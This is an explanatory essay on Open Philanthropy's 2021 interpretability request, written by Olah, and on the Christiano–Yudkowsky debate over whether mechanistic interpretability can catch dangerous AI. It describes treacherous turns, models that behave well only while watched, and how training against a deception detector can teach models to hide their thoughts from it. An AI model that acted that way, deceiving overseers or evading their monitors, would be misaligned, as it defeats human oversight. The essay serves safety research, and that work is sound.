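# Open Philanthropy's 2021 interpretability request for proposals: Christiano's comments and Yudkowsky's doubts

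## What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2021, and Olah's case for it

In October 2021 the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited applications for funding in its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (RFP). By alignment it meant creating AI systems that are more capable than their designers but still robustly try to do what the designers intended. The RFP covered four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. The interpretability part offered money for mechanistic interpretability, which is research that tries to work out the algorithm a trained neural network runs from the weights and activity inside it.

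Chris Olah wrote the interpretability text. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the request, posted it on 29 October 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, so it is cited as Bergal and Beckstead (2021), *Interpretability*. Bergal explained in the comments that the two had given Olah feedback and posted on his behalf because they didn't want to commit him to answering readers. Olah had led an interpretability team at OpenAI and by then worked at Anthropic, whose research plans he discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.

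A week later, on 5 November, Paul Christiano wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* that he "basically totally" agreed with the request. Filan (2021), interviewing Christiano that December, introduced him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is much more pessimistic about this research, seems never to have published a reply to the request itself.

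### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output from the layer before it by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum on if it is positive and zero if it isn't. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the neuron's activation is max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. Training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs are good, so engineers end up with a great many numbers that work but no explanation of why they work.

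Olah's request grew out of the Circuits thread, a series of articles that he and colleagues published in the journal Distill from March 2020. Most of them concern InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines the main terms. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network represents, such as a curve at a given angle or a floppy ear. Often one neuron represents one feature, but more generally a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. For instance, one neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cars because its incoming weights make it respond to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top.

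Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that a neuron really detects curves. They generated images to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They looked at the photographs that activated it most, tested it with artificial curves, and rotated pictures to show that one detector's response faded as the response of the detector for the next angle grew. They also found a procedure for detecting curves in the neuron's incoming weights, checked that later neurons use its output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals, and built a working imitation by setting weights by hand. They conceded that none of this rules out the neuron also responding to something else in rare cases.

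Other neurons are hard to interpret this way. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the images that excite it show no subtle quality common to all three. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations that nobody can examine individually.

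Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore save neurons by spreading a feature thinly over ones that mainly serve another purpose, though this makes the network harder for people to interpret. InceptionV1 does this with cars. One layer has a clean car detector, and the next spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

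### Why read the weights at all

Olah begins his argument in the request with the limits of testing. He thought developers could test for safety problems that are easy to anticipate or obvious in a model's behavior, and that human feedback would probably fix them. He saw much less reason to expect a fix for problems nobody thought to test for.

Even a problem that developers foresee may survive training, because a model can behave well on its training data and fail in a new setting. In the extreme case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn, the model understands that it is in training, behaves well for that reason, and pursues other goals once training is over. Good behavior in a test is then no evidence of good behavior later. In Open Philanthropy's main request, Bergal and Beckstead also worried about a failure without deceit, in which a system remains capable in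 an unfamiliar setting but pursues an objective nobody wanted. They hoped that interpretability would help with this failure in particular.

Programmers face a milder version of the same difficulty, and they read the code as well as test it. Reviews, careful engineering and sometimes formal verification catch faults that no test would have triggered, and all of these depend on people being able to understand the program. Olah proposed to treat a network's parameters as the assembly instructions of a complex program, and to translate them back into algorithms a person can read. Auditors could then look for unforeseen faults as software reviewers do. Olah's slides in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* compare the network to code whose variables nobody has yet identified, so a researcher must work out what each neuron stands for before working out what the weights between neurons do.

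Olah's case depends most on the claim that such a translation exists. *Zoom In* and its sequels support that claim on a small scale, for one family of image models. As evidence that reading a network can turn up surprises, Olah cited an analysis of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Researchers found neurons related to religion, pregnancy, mental health, disability and LGBT status, and could trace uses of them that looked worrying. For example, an "Asian culture" neuron raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured." Work on bias in machine learning had mostly focused on race and gender, so the inspection found things testers hadn't looked for. The analysis is weaker evidence about treacherous turns, since nothing in CLIP was acting to avoid detection.

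Olah was optimistic about interpretability before the request. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which another researcher wrote after long exchanges with him and offered as an interpretation, compares the work to running a compiler backwards. The resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network and a person could understand it. According to this account, Olah's belief that very strong interpretability is possible at all was one of his biggest differences from many others in AI safety. His team also had a way to check its progress, in which one researcher secretly alters a network and a second has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The alteration might, for example, make the network label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles.

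The same account includes a guess about how interpretability changes as models grow. Very simple models would be easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones would be confusing, because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Stronger models would form crisper concepts until around human level, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien. The account gives the example that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. One pair of image models is weak evidence for a trend that extends past human-level AI, but if the guess is right, the method would work well through the period when people first need it.

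### Understanding one network completely

Olah's requirements for applicants followed from this argument. Methods had to discover algorithms nobody anticipated, without assuming beforehand what computations a network contains, because a method that finds only what its users expect would share the weakness of a test. They had to apply to standard, widely used networks, and the labor they required couldn't grow exponentially with the size of the model. He preferred a rigorous understanding of a narrow part to a looser understanding of the whole. He also listed questions of special interest, including whether a model is deliberately deceiving its users. A modest definition of such deception is that the model internally represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. A stronger definition adds that the model represents another participant in the conversation and aims to persuade them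 of the falsehood.

As an aspirational goal he proposed to reverse engineer one modern network completely. "Completely" could mean several things, and Olah gave three:

- Researchers have a theory of what every neuron does and can prove it layer by layer. Taking the theories for one layer as given, they show that the weights leading to the next layer really do compute the features they have proposed for it. The same procedure could verify some kinds of safety claims.
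- Researchers can explain every parameter. The weights from a wheel detector to a car detector *must* be positive at the bottom and nowhere else, because that is where cars have wheels. Ideally the theory would predict weights nobody has looked at, or the effect of changing them, though Olah warned that such effects are often hard to predict even for a part one fully understands.
- Researchers can write the weights by hand, without consulting the original, and get the same network.

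He wrote that all three had roughly been achieved for the curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) had read the curve algorithm out of InceptionV1's weights and rebuilt it from scratch. Christiano's comments rely heavily on this experiment.

Nobody fully understood any non-trivial network in 2021. Researchers had come closest by far with InceptionV1, where they understood about 30% of the neurons, or roughly 3,000. Olah saw a complete account of InceptionV1 as only a milestone toward his final aim, a general method for understanding networks of any size and sophistication. But he thought one full success might make society much more willing to pay for the rest of the work.

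The first of his three research directions was to find more features and circuits. He recommended it to newcomers because it reliably produces results, and because practice with circuits guards against describing things that don't correspond to anything in the model, a constant danger in the field. Since the same features often recur in different networks, each one found should also make the next network easier to study. Continuing this work would eventually cover a whole network, provided that people can understand every feature in it, an assumption that Olah admitted "is doing a lot of work."

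The second direction was scale, which Olah called the main weakness of the approach. The largest circuit reverse engineered so far, the one for curves, had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. Olah hoped to close the gap by finding structure that lets researchers understand many parts at once, such as equivariance. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard mathematical definition, in which a function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), meaning that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. For example, InceptionV1 has ten copies of its curve detector, each at a different angle, and rotating the image by one step moves the ten activations along by one place.

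Suppose two layers each hold ten rotated detectors. That makes 100 pairs to study, but if the weights depend only on the angle between two detectors, ten patterns describe them all. Olah and colleagues compare this to noticing that a programmer has pasted the same function throughout a program, which means one needs to understand it only once. In the early layers of vision models, according to the request, such symmetry simplifies circuits by as much as 50 times. The same reduction across all of GPT-3 would still leave a gap of 70,000 times, and one of Olah's questions for applicants was whether language models contain any comparable symmetry. Symmetric detectors also aren't always exact copies, so treating them as identical can hide exceptions.

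He also sketched a solution in which an auditor needs to read only a fraction of the model. In an example he labeled fictional, researchers find that 0.1% of a language model handles all its social reasoning, and that any attempt to mislead people would have to show up there.

The third direction was to resolve polysemanticity, which Olah illustrated with an audit for bias, a stand-in for safety problems more broadly. If an auditor finds a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, the bias is obvious. But suppose the first neuron responds to wheels, women and trees, the neuron it excites responds to cars, nurses and waterfalls, and several others overlap with both. The connection might encode the stereotype, or only that cars have wheels. The weight is the same in either case, so an auditor could read it correctly and still miss the bias. Olah asked whether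 researchers could "unfold" such a network into a larger one with a single meaning per neuron, whether bigger models become less polysemantic by themselves, and whether training could discourage the mixing. Researchers have since made some headway on InceptionV1 itself, where *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports splitting some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

One of the smaller ideas at the end of the text is to audit models the way programmers review changes to software. Programmers read only the lines that differ from the previous version. If successive models share most of their circuits, auditors might check only the new circuits.

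### The terms and the grants

Anyone could apply, whether at a university, at a company or working independently. Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million per project over at most two years. Applicants had to submit a project description of two to five pages that explained how success would reduce the risks the funder had in mind. Grantees had to submit a short progress report every six months. Open Philanthropy extended the application deadline from 10 January 2022 to 17 January.

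The awards date from April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first put the total for all directions at $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy raised the figure to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and by May 2025 it was $16,604,737, according to Good Ventures' list of the same title. That list names six interpretability recipients: David Bau (Northeastern), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford), Roger Grosse (Toronto) and Yonatan Belinkov (Technion). The first version listed Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang alongside Bau, Belilovsky, Fong and Grosse. Later versions omit both men and every other recipient who had no institution beside their name.

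The lists give only names and a single total, without project titles or a breakdown by research direction, so it is hard to judge from them how closely the funded work followed Olah's text. At the default ceiling, one project for each of the six would total at most $6 million. Bau's subject is clearer than the others' because Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern another $562,128 for his research on interpreting large language models.

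## Christiano's case for understanding small pieces completely

Paul Christiano's support for the request starts from his fear that a powerful AI will deliberately do something destructive that nobody wanted. He described his comments as off-the-cuff thoughts from someone who cares about alignment but isn't an expert in interpretability. He had become much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability over the previous four years and gave Olah a lot of credit for championing it during that time.

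### An early warning, and a part in training

Christiano doubted that deliberate destruction by a network would surprise researchers who had a reasonably complete account of how it was thinking. They could see that the model behaved well in training only because people were watching, and that it was able and inclined to do harm once it was in use. He thought even a partial account could clear up a lot of the disagreement about how models will behave in new situations. A warning might not be enough to make people fix the problem, but it would be a first step.

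Interpretability also has a role in many proposals for training safe AI. Developers might use it to find cases where a model would behave badly, to make sure the model never develops an intent to deceive, or to learn what the model knows about the world so they can judge its answers better. Christiano didn't know which of these would work out, but he thought interpretability was worth developing because so many proposals needed it. In a comment under Olah's text, he added that the research was also reasonably likely to help in unpredictable ways.

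Some of these uses require a more robust tool than others. Suppose developers have a detector for deceptive thoughts and penalize the network during training whenever the detector fires. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can reduce the penalty either by removing the deceptive thoughts or by changing how the network represents them until the detector misses them. Christiano expected this kind of training to end with the thoughts hidden from the detector, and he didn't know whether any interpretability method would ever be strong enough to prevent that. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about training against a detector. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah also thought that feedback on a model's reasoning could help but might produce a model that only looks transparent.

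Christiano thought the work was worth doing anyway. The tool would still provide the warning, and many of its uses in training would put less pressure on models to hide their thinking. For example, developers who discard each model that fails an inspection and train another also select for models that pass, but much more weakly than gradient descent does. A model might also learn to hide its thinking without such training, but Christiano thought this would be extremely hard and that careful observers would probably see it happening. Even if the most advanced models managed it, he thought studying weaker ones would teach researchers a huge amount. These are guesses about systems that didn't exist in 2021, and he had no experiment to support them.

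### Why scale can wait

Christiano worried less than Olah about scale and, if anything, leaned further toward understanding a tiny part of a network in extreme detail. He thought researchers almost never had a good understanding of what was going on in a network of any size, so making their methods fast enough for large models wouldn't help much.

Christiano thought that, in the worst case, there was a very good chance that people could eventually automate the literal steps a researcher takes, cheaply enough for the largest models. To illustrate with invented figures, if an automated analysis of a piece the size of the curve circuit cost $10, and researchers could study the pieces separately, analyzing all 3.5 million of them in GPT-3 would cost $35 million, a large but not impossible amount for an AI company. In the text that Bergal and Beckstead posted, Olah also thought that automation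 or large numbers of people might be crucial, though he considered both hard to study at the time.

Christiano also expected each completed example to teach researchers something about the general structure of networks and how to do the next one. He thought people who understood the task well enough could probably write an algorithm to do it at scale. His intuition was that computing costs were very unlikely to be the real obstacle. If they were, interpretability would be one of the easiest parts of machine learning to work on, and he would expect extremely rapid progress.

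Christiano said he would change his mind if people came to understand many small circuits without the work getting easier or anyone learning anything general. In 2021 there were too few examples to check this, because researchers had deeply understood very little beyond low-level vision. He didn't say how many examples would be enough, so it is hard to know when his condition has been met.

### Replacing the curve detectors

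Christiano was most excited by a result about the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the Circuits thread, reports that brightness, texture and color have little effect on them, and that they fire at only about 10% of the positions in an image.

Nick Cammarata, one of the article's authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of these neurons had responded to them. When the neuron fired strongly, the image reliably contained a curve. But the neuron fires weakly far more often than strongly, and when the researchers weighted each response by its strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total response. They attributed the rest to noisy images and to labeling errors, since many of the images contained subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. They may well be right, but a skeptic could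 still suspect from the remaining 45% that the neuron also detects something other than curves.

A replacement test can address that suspicion. Researchers write an algorithm that does only what they think the neurons do, replace the neurons with it, and measure how well the network still performs. If it performs as well as before, whatever the algorithm leaves out can't matter much, at least for the task they measured.

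The hand-built circuit in *Curve Circuits*, which assembles curves from lines and edges, is such an algorithm. Olah wrote the first version without looking at the original, and Cammarata expanded on it for the article. The artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones to drawn curves with a range of radii and angles. The researchers then ran a preliminary experiment inside InceptionV1. Christiano reports that setting the natural neurons' activations to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and that replacing them with the hand-written version recovered half of the loss.

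The result can be expressed as a recovery score:

recovery = (replaced − zeroed) / (original − zeroed)

Each word on the right stands for the accuracy of that version of the network. A score of 0 means that the replacement is no better than switching the neurons off, and a score of 1 means that it is as good as the original. Call the original accuracy A and treat the loss as 3.3 percentage points. The zeroed network then scores A − 3.3 and the network with the replacement scores A − 1.65, so

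recovery = [(A − 1.65) − (A − 3.3)] / [A − (A − 3.3)] = 1.65 / 3.3 = 0.5

Christiano thought that understanding pieces of a network well enough to replace them without loss was "the right game to be playing." He believed a fully successful replacement would be much stronger evidence than anything else people think they know about neural networks.

### How much a score of one half proves

A score of 0.5 is much less informative than a score of 1. Christiano's main worry is about the zero point of the scale. The later layers of a network learn to work with the signals they usually receive, so suddenly silencing ten neurons may hurt their performance because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because they need information about curves. In that case, almost any plausible signal might restore much of the lost performance.

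This table uses invented figures to show how that could happen. The crude stand-in makes every curve neuron fire moderately wherever the picture has a sharp edge, curved or straight.

| Version of the network (invented figures) | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.00% | 100% |
| Curve neurons set to zero | 66.70% | 0% |
| Crude stand-in | 68.20% | 45% |
| Hand-written curve detectors | 68.35% | 50% |
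| Retrained from scratch without the neurons | 69.00% | 70% |

In this example the hand-written detectors recover half the loss, as in the real experiment, but a stand-in that can't distinguish a curve from a straight line recovers nearly as much. In the last row, a network that never had curve neurons loses only one point, so most of the 3.3-point drop comes from the disruption of removing them. The network with the hand-written detectors also performs worse than the one that never had them.

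The real case may not be this bad. Curve neurons are silent at about 90% of positions, so later layers often receive zeros from them. But in training, all ten neurons are never silent when there is an obvious curve. Running the crude stand-in and the retrained network alongside the hand-written one would show how much this matters. A score near 1 would make the question less pressing, because a crude substitute is unlikely to score that high.

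Christiano also warned that the sample was small enough for the result to be noise, though he doubted that all of it was. If the researchers had tested 1,000 images (another invented number), an accuracy near 70% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, almost as large as the 1.65 points that the replacement recovered. Testing every version on the same images reduces the noise, but with a small sample the true recovery could still be well above or below one half.

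He also suspected that curve detectors are among the easiest circuits to understand, and that replacing even a single random neuron in an image model could be much harder. His largest reservation was that the researchers could predictably have gotten cleaner results by spending more time on the experiment. For example, their version worked in grayscale, while the original processes color.

### Finishing the job

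Christiano suggested "finishing the job" on curve detectors, then doing the same for another neuron of similar complexity, as a first applied project for someone interested in alignment. He thought the researchers had made the work harder than necessary, and his suggestions for making it easier depart from Olah's way of working.

Olah had rebuilt the circuit in InceptionV1's own architecture, one weight at a time. Christiano would accept any efficient function of the earlier neurons, such as a few lines of ordinary code. That makes it more plausible that the replacement will match the original or even beat it, which would give a recovery above 100%. He would also drop the search for patterns that explain many neurons at once, such as the symmetry among the ten curve detectors. Explaining one detector at one angle would be enough, although the effect on accuracy would be smaller and so harder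 to measure. Other parts of networks may have no such symmetry, so he thought researchers should accept even smaller pieces in future projects.

He would also let researchers look at the original. Olah's blind attempt was a simple guard against cheating, but in the long run Christiano wanted researchers to compare the two versions, study where they diverge, and improve the replacement. This makes it easier to pass the test without understanding anything, because someone could train a small network to imitate the curve neurons and recover all the lost accuracy. Christiano accepted that researchers would need a subtler judgment about whether they really understand the algorithm they have written, and thought this was in the nature of the work. A good score is therefore not enough, because someone also has to be able to explain the replacement.

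He was somewhat more excited about applying the method to large language models, which he thought were probably a better guide to the long-term problem. But he expected the core difficulties to be much the same as in vision, where newcomers could follow worked examples. He worried most that the project would be hard and that nobody would appreciate it enough, though less than he would have a few years earlier.

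### The Valley of Confused Abstractions

Christiano expected smaller models to be easier to work on. This conflicts with Olah's guess, which he drew as a graph, that as models grow, interpretability dips in a "Valley of Confused Abstractions," where models are too weak to form the concepts they need. If the valley is real, a researcher who chooses a small model for convenience may end up with the most confusing kind.

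Christiano was "a bit skeptical" of the valley. He feared that projects would move to larger models too early, because the most interpretable parts of a larger model are easier to understand, even though the least interpretable parts are harder. He thought researchers should in some sense aim at the hard parts. But he had almost no first-hand experience, and Olah had a lot, including with tiny models. So he acknowledged that a project on a model trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, might only clarify what it means to "understand" a linear regression.

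A later discussion, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, suggests that the answer depends on the kind of model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the valley exists for language, because single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. Olah replied that he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 to illustrate a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously.

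Olah still saw something like a valley in image models. An MNIST model with no hidden layer is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Larger MNIST models are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably more interpretable, and InceptionV1 even more so. Olah stressed that nobody had measured this systematically. He also listed explanations other than confused concepts: small image models may overfit their training data, larger ones may store fewer features in superposition, or the pattern may be a quirk of vision. He suspected that superposition was the most important factor for language models.

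Given these observations, Christiano's preference for small models seems sound for language but risky for images. His starter project avoids this risk because it uses a small piece of InceptionV1 rather than a small image model.

### Neurons with no simple meaning

Christiano doubted that researchers could fulfill Olah's hope of resolving polysemanticity in powerful systems. He expected many neurons to be complicated messes of unfamiliar concepts. A person could grasp only one aspect of such a neuron at a time, and it would often make sense only alongside many other neurons. He compared these neurons to a transistor in a computer, which takes part in whatever the machine is running, so it makes little sense to ask what it means. He admitted that he would also have predicted very polysemantic neurons in existing models, and that the success with curve detectors suggested he was wrong, or at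 least that things might stay simple for longer than he had expected.

His goal doesn't require neurons to have simple meanings, though. Researchers could still try to write an algorithm they fully understand that performs as well as the network. Christiano thought the feasibility of this might be closely tied to that of factored cognition, the idea that people can handle very hard problems by breaking them into parts they understand. Both depend on whether people can combine parts they understand, in ways they understand, into arbitrarily complex structures. Some of Christiano's proposals for training safe AI also depend on this, including iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, people and AI assistants split hard questions into easier ones and train a stronger model on the results.

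He saw some value in this even if interpretability failed. Research on factored cognition lacked compelling examples of machine learning systems that understand important things in ways people can't. If every attempt to rewrite a network in understandable parts failed, that network would be such an example, and researchers could then try other techniques on it.

A commenter under the post offered a candidate from neuroscience, a fairly simple network that uses electron microscope images of fly neurons to identify which neurotransmitter, or chemical messenger, each one releases. It distinguishes six neurotransmitters, with an average accuracy of 87% for single synapses and 94% for whole neurons. Jan Funke, one of the researchers, says in his abstract for the Simons Foundation's *Computer Vision Interest Group Seminar* that humans don't seem able to do this. Janelia's *High school student helps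 transform ‘crazy idea’ into innovative research tool* (2024) traces the project to a walk in Berlin in 2019, when Funke and colleagues discussed how to get more information from wiring diagrams of insect brains, which don't show how one neuron's signal affects the next.

The commenter guessed that Christiano meant things people can't understand even in principle, and this case may not be one of them. Funke's team suspected that the network detects subtle differences in the size and shape of vesicles, the small sacs that hold the neurotransmitter. If so, people could learn to look for them too. That would make the network an example of what Olah calls microscope AI, in which people study what a trained model has learned in order to learn about the world.

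Another commenter proposed dividing a network into pieces by estimating the mutual information between sets of neurons, which measures how much knowing one set's activations reduces uncertainty about the other's. The estimate would come from the errors of a model trained to predict one set's activations from the other's. Christiano asked what anyone would do with the result. For example, if half of a layer explains 40% of the variance in the other half, and a bigger predictor might raise this toward 55%, what would follow from the number being high or low?

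The commenter answered that if two halves share little information, researchers can understand one before the other. They could group neurons this way at every level, or even train networks to split more cleanly. This would help divide up the work, but two parts that share no information can still combine in a later layer, and someone would have to understand that step too. The commenter also suggested generating different inputs that produce the same activations in a chosen set of neurons, to see which differences don't affect those neurons. Christiano thought this could reveal something about what the neurons do, much as existing visualization methods can. He mostly wanted people to develop such techniques as part of a focused project to understand what a model is thinking, and wasn't sure what to make of them in isolation.

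## Yudkowsky's case that interpretability will come too late

Yudkowsky bluntly assessed Olah's research in an online chat in early September 2021, several weeks before Open Philanthropy published its request. An edited transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, came out that November, the same month as Christiano's comments, but Yudkowsky wasn't replying to the request or the comments. A guest had asked how he felt about the AI safety community, and he answered, "Very grim." He thought almost everybody in it was avoiding the hard problems.

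Yudkowsky said Olah would get "far too little done far too late." He expected people to face an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most kinds of thinking, without being able to align it. By then, he thought, researchers would be able to point to an interesting pattern in one layer's attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier words, but not to say whether the system was plotting to kill everyone. In the same passage, he praised Olah for trying to do work "on a pathway to anything important at all," which he thought made Olah exceptional. He considered Christiano's foundational ideas all wrong, but thought ten more people like Christiano might get something right.

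One anonymous participant objected that Yudkowsky undervalued small problems, since people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky doubted that they disagreed about how much small steps can achieve over decades. He suspected that the participant expected AGI to come later, and alignment to be easier, than he did. He expected to end up with a "completely inscrutable model" that would kill everyone if given more computing power, and a pile of papers about small problems that had never led to anything bigger.

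Whether interpretability will come too late therefore depends on how much time is left and how much work there is to do. At the start of the transcript, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%, which on its own could leave decades for research. Competition makes Yudkowsky's deadline tighter. He expected rivals to build their own AGI between three months and two years after the first one, and he thought one of them would eventually run it at a lethal level. Most of the alignment work would have to be ready before then. His 2021 verdict was a judgment, since he didn't estimate how fast interpretability was advancing.

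### Whether anyone could read the plan

In June 2022 Yudkowsky set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, an essay that MIRI also publishes on its website. Like Olah, he thinks researchers can't determine what an AI wants by watching its behavior. He thinks they would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he says they have a time limit, and the first system capable of killing everyone has to be safe the first time it runs. His standard for success is low. He would accept an AGI that did something powerful enough to keep others from building a deadly one, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

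Four of the essay's numbered points concern interpretability. In point 25, Yudkowsky writes that nobody has any idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices," and that graphs of attention don't help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" He is arguing that we can't find out, at least with the tools of 2022. He assumes that answers to small questions about a network won't add up to an answer to the large one in time, whereas Christiano expected that they would.

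Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in March 2021, in comments on a draft by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to get GPT-3 to give the best health advice it could. Yudkowsky replied that the network plainly contained a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the network apply it. He wrote that everyone would die at once if AGI was still this opaque when it surpassed people. He was more hopeful about any method that looked for the knowledge inside the network than about methods that trained the network from outside.

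Point 33 is more pessimistic, because it would apply even if researchers had perfect tools. Yudkowsky thinks that the contents of GPT-3 are "very likely, incredibly alien," so that even someone who could see what the numbers represent would find little that translates into human thought. If so, people could not find out what an AI intends or repair it by editing concepts they recognize. The argument depends on an AI's concepts ceasing to resemble human ones before people need to read them. Olah had guessed that this would happen only beyond roughly human level, and Yudkowsky offers no experiment to support his view.

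Christiano replied to the essay the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" about AI minds being alien. He argued that an AI might learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, and might do science in a way people would recognize. It might also transform the world by being fast and cheap, well before it understood much that people don't. His argument was about the first powerful systems, and he agreed that AI would eventually become far superhuman.

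His proposal to rewrite networks in understandable parts might avoid some of the problem, but someone would still have to recognize a plan to deceive spread across thousands of those parts.

A similar gap came up in the 2021 chat, where the AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested constraining AI with mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky answered that one can prove error bounds on a network's arithmetic without learning anything about what the network is trying to do. Even if AI moved to more legible structures, he thought, any that a machine learned automatically would lack comments and match human concepts badly. This matters for Olah's hope of verifying a network layer by layer, because that depends on theories of what each neuron represents, and Yudkowsky doubts people could get those right.

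### What a warning is good for

In point 26, Yudkowsky grants that interpretability might succeed. But even if researchers learned that a model still too weak to kill anyone was planning to do so, and the AI company DeepMind refused to run it, he thinks a less careful developer, such as Facebook's AI lab, would destroy the world two years later. Humanity would merely be "dying with more dignity." He adds that knowing one model has murderous plans doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger model without them.

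The argument about fixing unsafe systems depends on a political assumption, that nobody will stop the other developers, and a technical one, that finding a problem doesn't lead to a fix. If either is false, a warning is worth much more. Governments that took the warning seriously could halt development even if no researcher knew how to build a safe system, and researchers who knew how could offer developers something safer to run.

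In his comments to Cotra, Yudkowsky had been somewhat more positive about warnings. He thought that some idea of what a system was thinking would at least provide a few warning lights, and that dying in a more self-aware way could be a first step toward surviving. He said that if people can see only an AI's behavior, the warnings stop working once the AI is smart enough to manipulate people through what it does. If they can read its thoughts, it has to hide both those thoughts and its intention to hide them. He expected that to take a more capable AI, so interpretability would keep the warnings working for longer.

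Christiano shared much of the political pessimism. He thought the world might well respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the danger, and that a policy of not building powerful AI would be hard to achieve. Still, he gave such a policy a better chance of success than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving at all. He also thought safe AI systems could help by convincingly demonstrating the risk from unsafe ones.

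Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more about the technical assumption. Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant they can't learn anything from experiments beforehand. He thought researchers could, for instance, study models that behave well only to look aligned, and work toward standards of interpretability that nobody yet met. A dangerous but weak model would then be something to experiment on as well as a warning. Yudkowsky answers elsewhere in his essay that many problems will appear only in stronger systems, and that a repair made in a weak system may fail as the system improves. They disagree about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and in 2022 there was little evidence for either side.

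Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to OceanGate in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fiber submersible whose hull it had fitted with acoustic sensors and strain gauges. When critics said the hull would fail, the company pointed to these instruments. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are of little use unless people have a theory for working out which readings are dangerous and what to do about them.

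The example supports them only in part. The gauges picked up the change, and OceanGate had fired its director of marine operations after he warned in 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring wasn't enough. Someone with the authority to stop the dives could have used the gauge reading to save five lives, without knowing how to build a better hull.

### Training the warning away

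In point 27, Yudkowsky writes that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts favors better thoughts to some extent, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Christiano had already expected such training to end with the bad thoughts hidden.

Some invented numbers show how both can happen at once. Suppose a developer has 100 models, 50 of them dangerous, and a detector that catches 90% of the dangerous ones with no false alarms. If the developer discards every model that fails, 55 remain and five of them are dangerous. The dangerous share has fallen from 50% to 9%, which is real progress, but the detector can't catch the remaining five, so running it again won't help. Christiano had noted that gradient descent selects even more strongly for models that evade the detector.

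The argument counts against fixing a model by training it against a detector. It also counts against using that detector afterward to check whether the problem remains, because the detector is no longer trustworthy once developers have trained against it. The argument doesn't apply to a detector that they keep out of training and use only for inspection. In June 2022, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky attacks particular implementations, such as using interpretability tools for training, when future researchers will be free to choose others. He argued that predicting a research program will fail requires considering its best versions and asking whether the objections will still hold once people know more.

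Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, had defended one such version in the discussion of Cotra's draft. He thought that if a model was actively trying to fool the tools, developers would already have failed. But he considered gradient descent too simple to fool a careful overseer, so he thought developers could use the tools during training to keep a deceptive model from forming. Cotra preferred not to expose the tools to pressure from training.

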